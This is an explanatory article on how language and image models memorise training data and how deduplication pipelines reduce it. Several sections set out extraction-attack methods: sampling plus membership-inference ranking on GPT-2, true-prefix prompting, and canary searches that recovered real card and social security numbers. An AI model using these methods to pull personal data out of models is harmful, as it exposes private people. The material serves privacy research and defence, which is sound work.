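# Deduplicating training data against memorisation, and its limits for short personal details

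## Memorisation, extraction and repeated training data

Memorisation means that a model has stored an item of its training data closely enough to reproduce it, exactly or nearly. The item can be a software licence, a news headline, a photograph or somebody's phone number. Extraction is the recovery of such an item by querying the model. Both matter because developers train large models on text and pictures collected in bulk from the web, and much of that material describes private people or belongs to somebody. Companies now train their chatbots to refuse requests for training text, but extraction remains a risk in commercial products, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (2026).

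*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) reports that image generators are orders of magnitude more likely to memorise a picture that is repeated in the training data than one that is not. Language models show the same tendency. Deduplication is the removal of repeated passages, documents or images from a training set before training. It should therefore leave a model with less to reproduce.

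### How the models learn

A language model works on tokens, the units into which software splits text, usually words or parts of words. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training consists of going through documents position by position, comparing the model's prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusting the model's internal numbers (its parameters) so that the actual token becomes a little more probable. For a document made of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, training lowers the quantity

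loss = −log [ f(x₁) · f(x₂ | x₁) · … · f(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) ]

where f is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. To write new text, a program draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

This formula does not distinguish learning English from memorising a document. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) points out that a model would get the best possible score by memorising which token follows every prefix (the text before it) in the training set. A model can do suspiciously well on a few training passages even when the average gap between its scores on training text and new text is small. For some years, many researchers thought that large models could not memorise at scale because this gap was small. For GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in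 2019, it was only about 10%.

Most image generators are diffusion models, which are trained to remove noise from images. In training, a program takes a clean image x, picks a random step t and mixes in random noise ε, producing √aₜ·x + √(1−aₜ)·ε. The number aₜ falls from 1 at the first step, where the image is intact, to 0 at the last, where only noise remains. The model predicts the noise from this mixture, and training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. To generate a new image, software starts from pure noise and applies the model repeatedly, removing a little noise each time until an image is left.

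A text-to-image diffusion model also receives a numerical encoding of a caption, both in training and in use, which steers the noise removal towards images that match the words. If one picture appears thousands of times with the same caption, the model can keep its training error low by steering directly towards that picture whenever it receives that caption.

### Memorised is not the same as extractable

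Researchers measure extraction in several ways, and the figures differ so widely that it matters which way a paper uses.

One way to measure memorisation is to give the model no prompt and count how much of its output copies the training data. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, counted a generated token as memorised if it was part of a 50-token run that appears word for word in the training set. Unprompted generation comes closest to what an ordinary user might run into by accident.

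One test for memorisation is to feed the model the true prefix of a training passage and check whether it produces the true continuation. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual version, which splits 100 tokens into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token continuation. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, call text that emerges in this way discoverable, and estimate that it makes up roughly 1% of the training data for many models. Only someone who already has the training data can run the test, so Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024), in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, treat the result as an upper bound on what an outsider could extract. The bound is not strict, because they also note that some passages emerge under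 other prompts but not under their own prefix.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues define extractable text as training text that an outsider without the training data can elicit with some prompt. This is the definition that matters for privacy. Under it, the first large study of GPT-2 could confirm the extraction of only about 0.00001% of the training data, whereas prompting other models with true prefixes brought out 1%. Most of that gap arose because earlier researchers had to look up each output by hand, so they probably recovered much more training text than they could confirm. When Nasr, Carlini and colleagues searched the public training sets of nine open models automatically, they found between about 365,000 and 2.9 million distinct 50-token training passages in a billion tokens of output from each model.

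A match alone doesn't prove memorisation, however, because a capable model can complete a sentence it has never seen if the ending is predictable. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, therefore compare training text with similar text from after training ended. They prompted OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, with 50-token prefixes from 5,000 Wikipedia passages in its training set and 5,000 newer ones. With 10-token endings, the model reproduced the endings of 7.54% of the training passages, but the test also flagged text outside the training data at a rate of 1.84%. With 50-token endings, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

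Memorisation of short personal details can be hard to establish because a model may guess them correctly. For example, a model could produce an email address by joining a person's name to their employer's domain, without having memorised the address. The digits of a phone number are much harder to guess, so a correct number is better evidence of memorisation.

A model can also store text that is very unlikely to be extracted from it. Cooper and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on the novel *The Da Vinci Code*. They counted 68.5% of the text as memorised because the model gave the book's sentences high probabilities compared with those in a newer book by the same author. Yet only 12.3% of the text would be likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts.

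Images need a looser standard, since two copies of a photograph rarely match in every pixel. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues count an image as extracted when its average pixel difference from a training image falls below a set threshold. They acknowledge that this definition is narrow. It excludes a new, recognisable portrait of a real person if the portrait matches no particular training photograph, although the person may object to it just as much.

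### What came out of GPT-2

Most later work on the subject starts from the study by Carlini and colleagues. They chose GPT-2 because both the model and the sources of its training data were public, which limited the harm their findings could do. They worked in two stages.

The first step was to generate 600,000 text samples of 256 tokens each. A third of the samples started from an empty prompt, a third also did but used settings that made the output more varied, and a third started from a few words of web text.

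The second stage was membership inference, which means judging from the model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. The simplest version ranks the samples by the probability the model gives them, on the theory that memorised text scores high. This worked badly because GPT-2 also gave high probability to sequences such as the numbers from 1 to 100, and to a single phrase repeated many times. So the team looked for samples that GPT-2 rated as much more probable than a second measure suggested, for instance a smaller model's probability or the size of the text after ordinary file compression. Text that GPT-2 rates as very likely but that the compressor cannot shrink much is a good candidate for memorisation.

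The team picked 1,800 samples from the top of these rankings, searched the web for each by hand, and had OpenAI check them against the real training data. They confirmed 604 as memorised, about one in three. The share rose to two in three with the best combination of prompt and ranking measure. The 604 samples make up 0.1% of all 600,000, but this is a minimum, since nobody inspected the other 598,200.

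Many of the extracted samples were harmless, including 109 of news, 54 of licences and terms of use, and others of log files and scripture. A smaller part contained personal details: 46 samples had the names of individuals outside the news, 32 had contact details (half for businesses and half for private people) and 15 had online pseudonyms. In *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?*, a plain-language account of the work, Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) put names and contact details at about 13% of the memorised examples. The model reproduced one person's address, email, phone and fax numbers together, although they appeared on only six web pages. The person had made these details public for a professional purpose, but a model can reproduce them in any conversation.

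The most quoted result in "Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" is that GPT-2 memorised some strings found in only one training document. The paper lists nine such random-looking sequences, from 10 to 87 characters long. Its definition counts the documents that contain a string and ignores repeats within each document, and the nine sequences occurred between 10 and 311 times within their one document. OpenAI also ran through the training set about 12 times, so even the rarest of the nine came up about 120 times in training. In a related test on web links from one long list, the largest GPT-2 reproduced every link that occurred 33 times or more and missed those that occurred 17 times or fewer.

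The finding does show a limit of deduplication. OpenAI had already removed duplicate documents from GPT-2's training data, but that step could not remove strings repeated within a single page, and such repetition is more common than one might expect. The memorised strings included links from a set of leaked emails. Each reply in an email thread quotes the messages before it, so a link typed once can occur dozens of times in a single file.

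### Why web data is full of repeats

Some of the repetition arises because Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages from which most text datasets start, visits the same sites repeatedly. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of German academic web pages built up over many crawls, 786 million extracted documents contained only 111 million different texts. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, deduplication reduced the web portion of the data from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion.

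Web text also contains repetition that crawlers did not introduce. Websites generate pages from templates, so thousands of flight advertisements differ only in their cities and dates. Sites have to reproduce licences and legal notices, and bots post the same reply in many places. Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence advertising wedding designs 61,036 times in C4, a popular web dataset whose makers had already tried to remove duplicates. Exact copies are most common among short pages. In the web corpus that *CMASS* (2026) examines, about 20% of documents under 32 tokens had an exact copy, against 0.3% of those over 16,384 tokens. The largest groups of copies were mostly site boilerplate and the output of failed text extraction.

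News is a special case because newspapers reprint each other by design. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, sampled 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is higher, since the sample held only about 28% of the collection and so missed many matching articles. Of 150 matched pairs they sorted by cause, 52 were agency stories, 40 were shared between titles with the same owner and 22 were other licensed content. Another 27 were false matches, such as login pages. Reprints usually carry small changes, such as a different dateline or a missing credit, so a search for identical documents will miss them.

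Images spread across the web in much the same way. Many sites use the same stock photo or product shot, and each may resize or recompress it. Counting only files that match bit for bit therefore badly understates the repetition, which is why Nasr, Hayes and colleagues searched for near-duplicates among the 160 million training images of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator.

### Where short details slip through

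Deduplication suits this kind of bulk repetition well. It suits a phone number badly, and there are two separate reasons.

Deduplication software can miss short repeated details because it looks for matching documents or long shared passages. Lee and colleagues set the minimum passage length at 50 tokens, and a phone number is far shorter than that. If the same number appears at the foot of forty otherwise unrelated pages, the model trains on it forty times and the software finds no duplicates. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) suggests that some misses are unavoidable in any case, because a method that processes hundreds of gigabytes must use approximations and people can reasonably disagree about what a duplicate is.

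Models can also memorise text from a single document, in which case there is no second copy to remove. GPT-2 reproduced the usernames of six people from a chat log that appeared in exactly one training document. The GPT-2 study cannot settle whether a detail that occurs once, on one line, runs the same risk, because the one-document strings whose occurrences the team counted were all repeated within their document. Lee and colleagues do not rely on deduplication for the most sensitive material, such as bank passwords and medical records, which they think should never be in the training data.

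## How repetition makes text extractable

The GPT-2 study linked memorisation to repetition using a few dozen strings that happened to be in the data. To measure the link properly, researchers need to know how many times each string appeared in the training data, and ideally to choose that number themselves.

### Canaries and exposure

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) tested whether models memorise training data by adding artificial strings to it, called canaries. Each canary has a fixed part and a random part. In "The random number is 281265017", for example, the nine digits were drawn at random. Skill with English does not help a model predict those digits, so a model that predicts them well must have memorised them.

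The probability that the model gives the canary is not enough on its own, because it also depends on the wording and on the model. The team therefore compared the canary with every string they could have planted in its place. They sorted all these candidates by the probability the model gave them, and the canary's position in the list is its rank. They then defined

exposure = log₂(number of candidate strings) − log₂(rank of the canary)

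Nine digits allow 10⁹ candidates, and log₂(10⁹) is about 30. A canary ranked first has an exposure of about 30, the highest possible, because log₂(1) is 0. At rank 1,000, its exposure would be about 20. A canary that had no effect on the model would typically rank about halfway down the list, which gives an exposure of 1. Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses needed to find the canary by trying the candidates in order.

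The team added the canary to 5 MB of financial news and trained a small model of about 600,000 parameters on it. Of the billion candidates, the model gave the canary the highest probability, about 15 times that of the runner-up, which differed by one digit. In a similar run a single insertion was enough, although training on such a small dataset usually involves many passes over it.

High exposure does not mean that an ordinary user would stumble on the string. After "The random number is", the model's most probable next digit was 0, so a program that always takes the likeliest digit goes wrong at once. Carlini, Liu and colleagues wrote a search program that extends the most probable partial strings first. It found the canary in about 100,000 queries, against a billion for trying every candidate. In tests with about a billion candidates, the search always succeeded when the estimated exposure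 was above 33 and never when it was below 31. (The estimates can exceed the theoretical maximum because they come from a curve fitted to a sample.)

The team also trained models on the emails of individual employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. From these models, the same search recovered three of ten real social security and credit card numbers that appeared in the emails. Longer numbers need a higher exposure to be recovered. A 16-digit card number has 10¹⁶ possible values and a maximum exposure of about 53, and one card number with an exposure of 36 could not be recovered.

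The number of copies needed to make text extractable seems to depend on the rest of the training data. In a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, one insertion made a canary 1,000 times likelier than chance, and four put it at the top of the list. In Smart Compose, Google's email-completion model, which was trained on over a billion sequences, 10,000 insertions raised a canary's exposure only to 10. The comparison is rough because these are different kinds of model.

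Researchers still use the method. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies the same formula to fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. It also points out that exposure depends on the set of candidates, so figures from tests with different canaries can't be compared directly.

### The regeneration curve

Canaries are odd text, and searching for them relies on knowing their format. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how often models generate ordinary repeated text without being prompted for it. The models had 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on web text. The makers of these datasets had already removed duplicate pages, but millions of passages still occurred ten or more times in otherwise different pages.

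The team counted the copies of each 100-character sequence in the training data. They then generated a large amount of text without a prompt and counted how often each sequence appeared, scaling the counts to an output as large as the training set. As a baseline for comparison, a program that drew passages at random from the training data would produce a sequence with d copies about d times at that scale.

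The real models produced far less training text than that, but their output rose much faster with the number of copies. A sequence with 10 copies came out about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. If the rate grows as a power k of the number of copies, then

rate(d) = rate(1) · dᵏ, and 10ᵏ = 1,000, so k = 3.

Under this rule, doubling the number of copies of a passage makes a model regenerate it eight times as often, and removing five of ten copies cuts regeneration to an eighth. This suggests that deduplication should greatly reduce regeneration, and a model trained on deduplicated text did emit about 20 times less of its training text.

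The third power is an average across a huge number of sequences as copies increase from one to ten, and it does not predict what will happen to any one sequence. The data are also observational. Text that websites often repeat, such as licences and advertisements, tends to be formulaic, which may also make models more likely to reproduce it.

Kandpal and colleagues found that regeneration still rose steeply with repetition when they changed the set-up, including the length of the sequences, although the amount of regeneration changed. Models regenerated more training text when sampling was limited to the most probable tokens than when it included all tokens. A model with 345 million parameters regenerated more than one with 117 million at every number of copies, probably because of its size, since the two had nearly identical training. Doubling the number of passes through the training data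 roughly tripled regeneration for both rare and frequent sequences.

Doubling the number of passes, or epochs, makes the model train on every sequence twice as many times. If only the total number of encounters mattered, the third-power rule would predict a factor of eight rather than three. An extra pass therefore seems to have less effect than an extra copy, perhaps because it also repeats all the other sequences.

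An attacker also has to recognise the training text in the output. Kandpal and colleagues tested three of the ranking measures from the GPT-2 study on this task. They scored each by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen training sequence above a randomly chosen new one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Scores reached 0.90 for sequences with many copies in the training data, but all three measures scored close to 0.5 for sequences with one copy.

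However, sequences that appeared only once in the training data could sometimes be detected. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of new text, the best measure detected 10% of single-copy sequences and 60% of highly repeated ones. Attackers would still have difficulty because only about one generated sequence in 1,000 was a copy of training text. If all of those copied sequences had appeared only once in the training data, a million generated sequences would yield about 100 correct detections and 1,000 false alarms.

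### Prompting with the true prefix

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, which appeared at about the same time, uses the true-prefix test instead of unprompted generation. The team tested the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on a public dataset called the Pile. An ordinary random sample would contain almost no highly repeated text, so they sampled sequences of up to 500 tokens evenly across the range from 2 to about 900 copies in the dataset. They gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each sequence and counted the sequence as extractable if the model produced those 50 exactly.

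The extractable share rose with the number of copies, the size of the model and the length of the prefix. All three relationships were log-linear, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of percentage points. A tenfold larger model extracted 19 points more. For the largest model, lengthening the prefix from 50 to 450 tokens raised the share from 33% to 65%. These percentages are high because the sample over-represents repeated text. To check that the models were not just predicting likely text, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on other data. It completed about 6% of the sequences, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

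The steady rise in percentage points looks much milder than the third-power curve because the two tests measure different things. Without a prompt, a model has to produce the start of the passage by chance before it can continue it, and the rate for a single copy is so low that it can grow a thousandfold. A model given the true prefix skips that step, and the prompted test measures a share of sequences, which cannot rise above 100%. The prompted test is the relevant one for somebody who already has the text that comes before a phone number.

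Repetition had a weaker effect in two other families of models. In T5, a family that trains by filling in deleted words, a model with 3 billion parameters memorised 3.5% of sequences with 100 copies, against 53.6% for a GPT-Neo model of about the same size. The share T5 memorised also did not rise steadily with the number of copies. It was higher for sequences with 138 to 158 copies than for those with 159 to 196, apparently because the first group consisted mostly of blank space. The effects were orders of magnitude smaller in OPT, a family from Meta trained on a deduplicated dataset that overlaps with the Pile. Even the OPT model with 66 billion parameters memorised a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo. The paper leaves open whether careful data preparation or different data explains this.

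Later work supports the general trend. *FictionalQA* (2025) calls the effect of repetition the most widely corroborated result in research on memorisation. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) found the same roughly log-linear rise with the number of copies in its own models. But the slope depends on the model and the data, so these 2022 figures should not be applied to current systems.

### Random insertion in the Hubble models

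The studies of 2022 mostly relied on repetition already present in the training data, so they could not fully separate the effect of the copies from the effect of the kind of text that gets copied. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) solved this by randomly assigning each text inserted into the training data to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so differences between these groups are effects of the copies. The inserted texts were book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions. The researchers trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They first removed documents that already matched the inserted texts, and they trained twin models without the insertions for comparison.

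Most of the biographies described invented people. Each was a short text from a template, with a name, nationality, birthplace, birth date, university, occupation, email address and a long random identifier. Wei and colleagues then tried to tell the inserted texts from similar ones that they had left out, using only how probable the model found each text. The scores for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens work like those in Kandpal and colleagues' test, with 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect separation:

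| Copies in training | Biographies | Passages from little-read books |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.538 | 0.539 |
| 4 | 0.652 | 0.556 |
| 16 | 0.897 | 0.732 |
| 64 | 1.0 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Simple membership tests barely work on text with one copy, as the first row shows. The biographies became detectable at fewer copies than the book passages did, which matters for personal details.

Extraction followed a similar pattern. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, 16 copies were enough for close to 100% accuracy when the attacker already had most of the biography and wanted one missing detail. With only the person's name, accuracy was much lower. The model reliably produced email addresses under every kind of prompt. It could complete the random identifier when given the whole preceding biography, but when given only the name it continued with a generic remark. Wei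 and colleagues treat all these results as lower bounds, since better prompts might extract more.

The experiment also settles the question raised by the Smart Compose result. With the same number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less on nearly every test than those trained on 100 billion. Memorisation therefore depends on how frequent a text is relative to the whole training set, and a raw count of copies can mislead. The final model did not memorise the texts when all the copies fell in the first quarter of training, but it memorised more when they all fell in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout.

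Increasing model size has the opposite effect. The 8-billion-parameter model memorised more than the smaller one at the same number of copies, and it began memorising at fewer copies. Commercial models are larger than Hubble and also train on far more text (Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens), so it is hard to say how many copies would be enough in one of them.

Hubble does not check the third-power figure, because all its tests either prompt the model or score a given text. Its copies are also whole documents repeated word for word, unlike a phone number that appears on forty different pages. Wei and colleagues came closer to that case by training further models on reworded versions of each biography. The personal details could still be extracted, so repeating the facts was enough even though the sentences around them changed. At high numbers of copies, an attacker who had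 only the name could extract more from the larger of these models than from the model trained on identical copies.

### What a single copy does

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can memorise text from a single copy. They used Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. They found that 94% of the sequences the 6.9-billion-parameter model had memorised occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples. They then read the other 6%, which looked like text memorised from very few copies. About half were templates whose variable part was already in the prompt. Most of the rest were slight variants of more common text, which the count had missed, or predictable patterns such as number sequences.

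In a direct experiment, researchers resumed training from a saved stage of the model, inserted a new 256-token sequence once, and measured the longest stretch the model could then reproduce. Even at its best, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced only about 12 tokens in a row, and about 5 when the sequence's tokens were shuffled. Recall peaked within 100 training steps and then faded. It was weaker still when each step covered more data, as in real training.

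Huang and colleagues conclude that memorising an arbitrary passage from one copy is extremely unlikely in models of this size. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more study of how models change during training, interprets the later evidence, including Hubble, the same way. The case for this conclusion is strong for long passages but weaker for short details, because 12 tokens is about the length of a phone number or an email address. The digits of a phone number, however, are probably closer to the shuffled text, where the model managed only 5 tokens.

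### Why the curve is steeper than proportional

Kandpal and colleagues expected a well-behaved model to generate text twice as often if it appeared twice as often in training. The actual increase was steeper. They had no explanation for this and called it a new phenomenon that deserved study. *Duplication, Memorization, and Privacy in Language Modeling*, the slides for a talk by Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel on the work, lists as an open question whether theory would predict the steeper increase.

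Models forget, and this is the best-supported part of the explanation for why repetition makes text extractable. When Carlini, Liu and colleagues followed a canary through training, its exposure jumped each time the model trained on the batch that contained it. Between those times, its exposure fluctuated and sometimes fell. Hubble's models forgot texts that stopped appearing after the first quarter of training.

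In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) worked out whether each training update pushed Pythia towards or away from reproducing sequences it had memorised. Training on a sequence pushed the model towards reproducing it, and the push was stronger for memorised sequences than for others. But for memorised sequences with more than five copies, the rest of the training data kept pushing the model away. The copies seem to be necessary because they keep restoring what other text overwrites. Memorised sequences with five copies or fewer mostly escaped this pressure, so they did not need restoring.

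This evidence is limited because Eichin and colleagues studied 128 sequences and simulated the updates at saved stages of training instead of following the real ones. They also count sequences with few copies as truly memorised, whereas the audit by Huang and colleagues suggests that many such cases are templates or miscounts.

Forgetting could make extractability rise steeply with the number of copies. If the effect of one copy fades before the next arrives, scattered copies leave almost nothing behind, while closely spaced ones build on each other. Doubling the number of copies would then more than double their effect. This explanation is conjecture, because Eichin and colleagues measured the forgetting but did not derive the shape of the curve from it.

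Another possible reason is that the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small gains multiply. If ten copies instead of one made each token 32% more probable, a 100-character sequence of roughly 25 tokens would become about 1,000 times more probable (1.32²⁵ ≈ 1,000). This is also conjecture, and the evidence does not quite fit it. If it were right, longer sequences should have a steeper curve, but Kandpal and colleagues found nearly the same shape at every length they tried. The explanation could still hold if only the first few tokens are hard to produce and the rest follow almost automatically, but none of these studies tests that.

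## How duplicates are found and removed in text

Comparing every document in a web corpus with every other is impractical. C4, the web dataset that Lee and colleagues cleaned, holds about 360 million documents, which form about 65 quadrillion pairs. Practical methods sort the text or reduce it to short codes, so that copies end up next to each other and software only has to compare neighbours. The methods differ in the unit they compare (a whole document, a paragraph, a line or any run of tokens) and in how much difference between copies they tolerate.

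### Repeated passages and the suffix array

A suffix is everything from some position in a text to its end. The word "banana" has six of them: banana, anana, nana, ana, na and a. In alphabetical order they look like this:

| Suffix | Starts at letter | Letters shared with the suffix above |
|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | – |
| ana | 4 | 1 |
| anana | 2 | 3 |
| banana | 1 | 0 |
| na | 5 | 0 |
| nana | 3 | 2 |

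The suffix array is the middle column, 6 4 2 1 5 3. It stores only positions, because the letters can be read from the text. Any string that occurs twice begins two suffixes, and alphabetical order puts suffixes with the same beginning together, so one pass down the list finds every repeat. Here "ana" and "anana" share their first three letters, so "ana" occurs at positions 2 and 4. With a minimum length of three letters, the scan would report this match and ignore the two letters that "na" and "nana" share.

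Lee and colleagues do the same with a whole dataset. Their program joins all the documents into one sequence, builds its suffix array, and records every pair of neighbours that share at least their first 50 tokens. The team set this minimum high to avoid false matches. The program then cuts only the shared passage from one of the two documents. For the 350 GB of C4, the array was 1.5 TB. A machine with 96 processor cores built it in under 12 hours and removed the duplicates in less than an hour more.

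Exact substring matching finds repeated text that comparisons of whole documents or paragraphs miss. One drop-down menu listing the months occurred 156,000 times in Common Crawl, and according to the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), only exact substring matching could identify it.

Cutting duplicate passages out of documents can also damage them. Extracting text from web pages often loses a word or two, so two copies of a passage match only in part, and the cut leaves stray words behind. For this reason, *MAP-Neo* (2024) removed similar lines from its Chinese corpus instead.

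### Near-duplicate documents and MinHash

A suffix array finds only identical runs. The flight advertisements in C4 change a city or a date every few words, so two of them may never share 50 tokens in a row. To catch such pages, Lee and colleagues describe each document by its set of 5-grams, here runs of five consecutive words. They measure the overlap of two sets A and B with the Jaccard index:

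J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity J of two documents is the number of 5-grams found in both divided by the number found in either. A 100-word text with no repeated phrases has 96 5-grams. Changing one word in the middle replaces five of them, so the two versions share 91 of 101 distinct 5-grams and J ≈ 0.90. Three scattered changes reduce J to 81/111, or about 0.73.

Computing J for every pair would again take 65 quadrillion comparisons. MinHash, a method that Andrei Broder published in 1997, estimates J from short signatures. It uses hash functions, which turn any piece of text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The program applies the same hash function to every 5-gram in two documents and keeps the smallest number from each document. Each distinct 5-gram across the two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two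 minimums match when that 5-gram is in both documents. The chance of a match is therefore J.

Lee and colleagues repeat this with 9,000 hash functions, so each document gets a signature of 9,000 numbers. They cut the signature into r = 450 bands of b = 20 numbers and treat two documents as a possible match if they agree on all 20 numbers in at least one band. Sorting or grouping the documents by band finds these agreements without any pairwise comparison. For two documents with Jaccard index s:

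- the chance that they agree on one number is s;
- the chance that they agree on a whole band is s^b;
- the chance that they disagree somewhere in every band is (1 − s^b)^r;
- so the chance of a possible match is 1 − (1 − s^b)^r.

At s = 0.8, the chance that a single band matches is s²⁰, or about 1.15%, but the chance that at least one of the 450 bands matches is about 99.5%. That chance drops to about 30% at s = 0.7 and about 0.04% at s = 0.5. The long bands make accidental matches unlikely, and the large number of bands gives similar documents many chances to match.

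The program then examines each possible match more closely. It computes the true Jaccard index and, if that is above 0.8, the edit similarity:

edit similarity = 1 − (edit distance) / (length of the longer document)

The edit distance is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one document into the other. It adds information because a set of 5-grams ignores the order of the phrases and how often each one occurs. Lee and colleagues count two documents as duplicates when the edit similarity, which is based on this distance, is also above 0.8. Two parking advertisements for different restaurants, Pop Tacos and Il Sole, share nearly all their wording and have an edit similarity of almost exactly 0.8.

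Finally, the program links matching documents into clusters and keeps one document from each. In C4, 1.8 million clusters were pairs, but 280 had more than 5,000 documents and the largest had 250,933. A cluster can include two documents that do not match each other if both match a third.

Few later pipelines pay for 9,000 hashes per document. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 112, in 14 bands of 8, for a web corpus of 15 trillion tokens, and treated any agreement on a band as a duplicate without a further check. A corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, which *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes, has 8 bands of 8. Öhman, Verlinden and colleagues (2023), in *The Nordic Pile*, had machines with at most 256 GB of memory and made do with 10 hashes in 2 bands. The formula gives the cost of these savings:

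| Settings | Match at s = 0.5 | Match at s = 0.7 | Match at s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: 450 bands of 20 | 0.04% | 30% | 99.5% |
| FineWeb: 14 bands of 8 | 5% | 56% | 92% |
| *Wieszcz-XIX*: 8 bands of 8 | 3% | 38% | 77% |
| Nordic Pile: 2 bands of 5 | 6% | 31% | 55% |

The stated threshold of a pipeline can therefore mislead. Öhman and colleagues set theirs at a Jaccard index of 0.5, but their two bands would bring barely half of the pairs at 0.8 to the point where the program applies it. (They also count runs of ten characters instead of five words, so the same index does not mean quite the same thing.)

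### Hashes of paragraphs and Bloom filters

The simplest way to remove exact duplicates is to hash each document and delete any whose hash has come up before. This takes one pass and little memory, and most pipelines do it first so that MinHash has fewer documents to process.

The same method works on smaller units of text. The makers of C4 hashed paragraphs and removed the repeats. For RealNews, a collection of 31 million news articles, the makers hashed only the first 100 characters of each article, which misses copies that differ in those characters. Lee and colleagues found a Reuters report on motorcycles in RealNews that began with its dateline in one copy and with a photo caption in another.

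Hashes of billions of paragraphs take up a lot of memory, so many pipelines store them in a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a paragraph, the program applies several hash functions, each of which picks one position in the row, and sets those bits to 1. To check a paragraph, it looks at the bits in that paragraph's positions. If any of them is still 0, the paragraph is certainly new. If all are 1, the program treats the paragraph as a repeat, although other paragraphs may together have set those bits. This method therefore never misses an exact repeat but sometimes deletes text that occurs only once. With ten bits per paragraph and seven hash functions, this happens to just under 1% of new paragraphs. *MAP-Neo* set the rate at 0.1% for its Chinese corpus.

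Bloom filters can also catch near-copies if the program stores n-grams instead of whole paragraphs. *FLUX* (2026) describes a pipeline that removes a paragraph if more than 80% of its n-grams are already in the filter. The pipeline adds to the filter only the n-grams of paragraphs it keeps, and it removes a whole document if enough of its paragraphs are repeated.

Another way to match altered paragraphs is SimHash, a hash that gives similar texts similar codes. *Institutional Books* (2026), which describes a pipeline for scanned books, counts two paragraphs as duplicates if their 128-bit codes differ in at most five bits. The program splits each code into six bands. Five differing bits can fall in at most five bands, so duplicates must have at least one identical band, and the program needs to compare only paragraphs that do. With 1.4 billion paragraphs, that leaves about 667 candidates for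 each value of a band.

### What the large corpora use

MinHash is the most common method for deduplicating whole documents. *LSHBloom* (2024) lists GPT-3, Llama 3 and the Pile among the models and datasets whose makers used it. Others, including the makers of DCLM-Baseline, the web corpus presented in *DataComp-LM* (2024), use Bloom filters. The makers of RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon models, combined MinHash with substring removal. In small tests reported in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), MinHash alone gave worse models than substring removal alone, and using both was no better than substring removal alone. The makers still ran MinHash first because it scales more easily and leaves less text for substring removal, which takes more compute.

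The newest corpora still use the same few tools. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) runs exact hashing, MinHash and an edit-distance check in that order, much as Lee and colleagues did in 2021. When two documents match, it removes the one from the less trusted source or of lower quality. By contrast, *OPEN-1B* (2026) did no deduplication of its own. It combined DCLM-Baseline with an educational subset of FineWeb and left in any overlap between them, although both come from the same public crawls.

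| Corpus | Unit | Method | What counts as a duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (2020), web part | document | MinHash | similar signatures |
| RefinedWeb (2023) | document, then passage | MinHash, then exact substrings | agreement on 1 of 450 bands of 20; then identical text |
| Dolma (2024), web part | web address, document, paragraph | Bloom filter | identical text |
| FineWeb (2024) | document, within one crawl | MinHash | agreement on 1 of 14 bands of 8 (about 75% similar) |
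| DCLM-Baseline (2024) | paragraph and document | Bloom filter of n-grams | n-grams mostly in the filter already |
| Dolma 3 (2025), for *Olmo 3* | document, then passage | hash, MinHash, suffix array | identical; near-identical; a repeated run of 500 bytes |
| *FLUX* (March 2026) | paragraph, then document | Bloom filter of n-grams | over 80% of n-grams in the filter |
| Index-1.9B (July 2026) | document, then passage | MinHash, suffix array | similar signatures; identical text at any position |
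| *Institutional Books* (August 2026) | paragraph | SimHash | at most 5 of 128 bits differ |
| *Wieszcz-XIX* (October 2026) | document | MinHash | Jaccard index of at least 0.8 |
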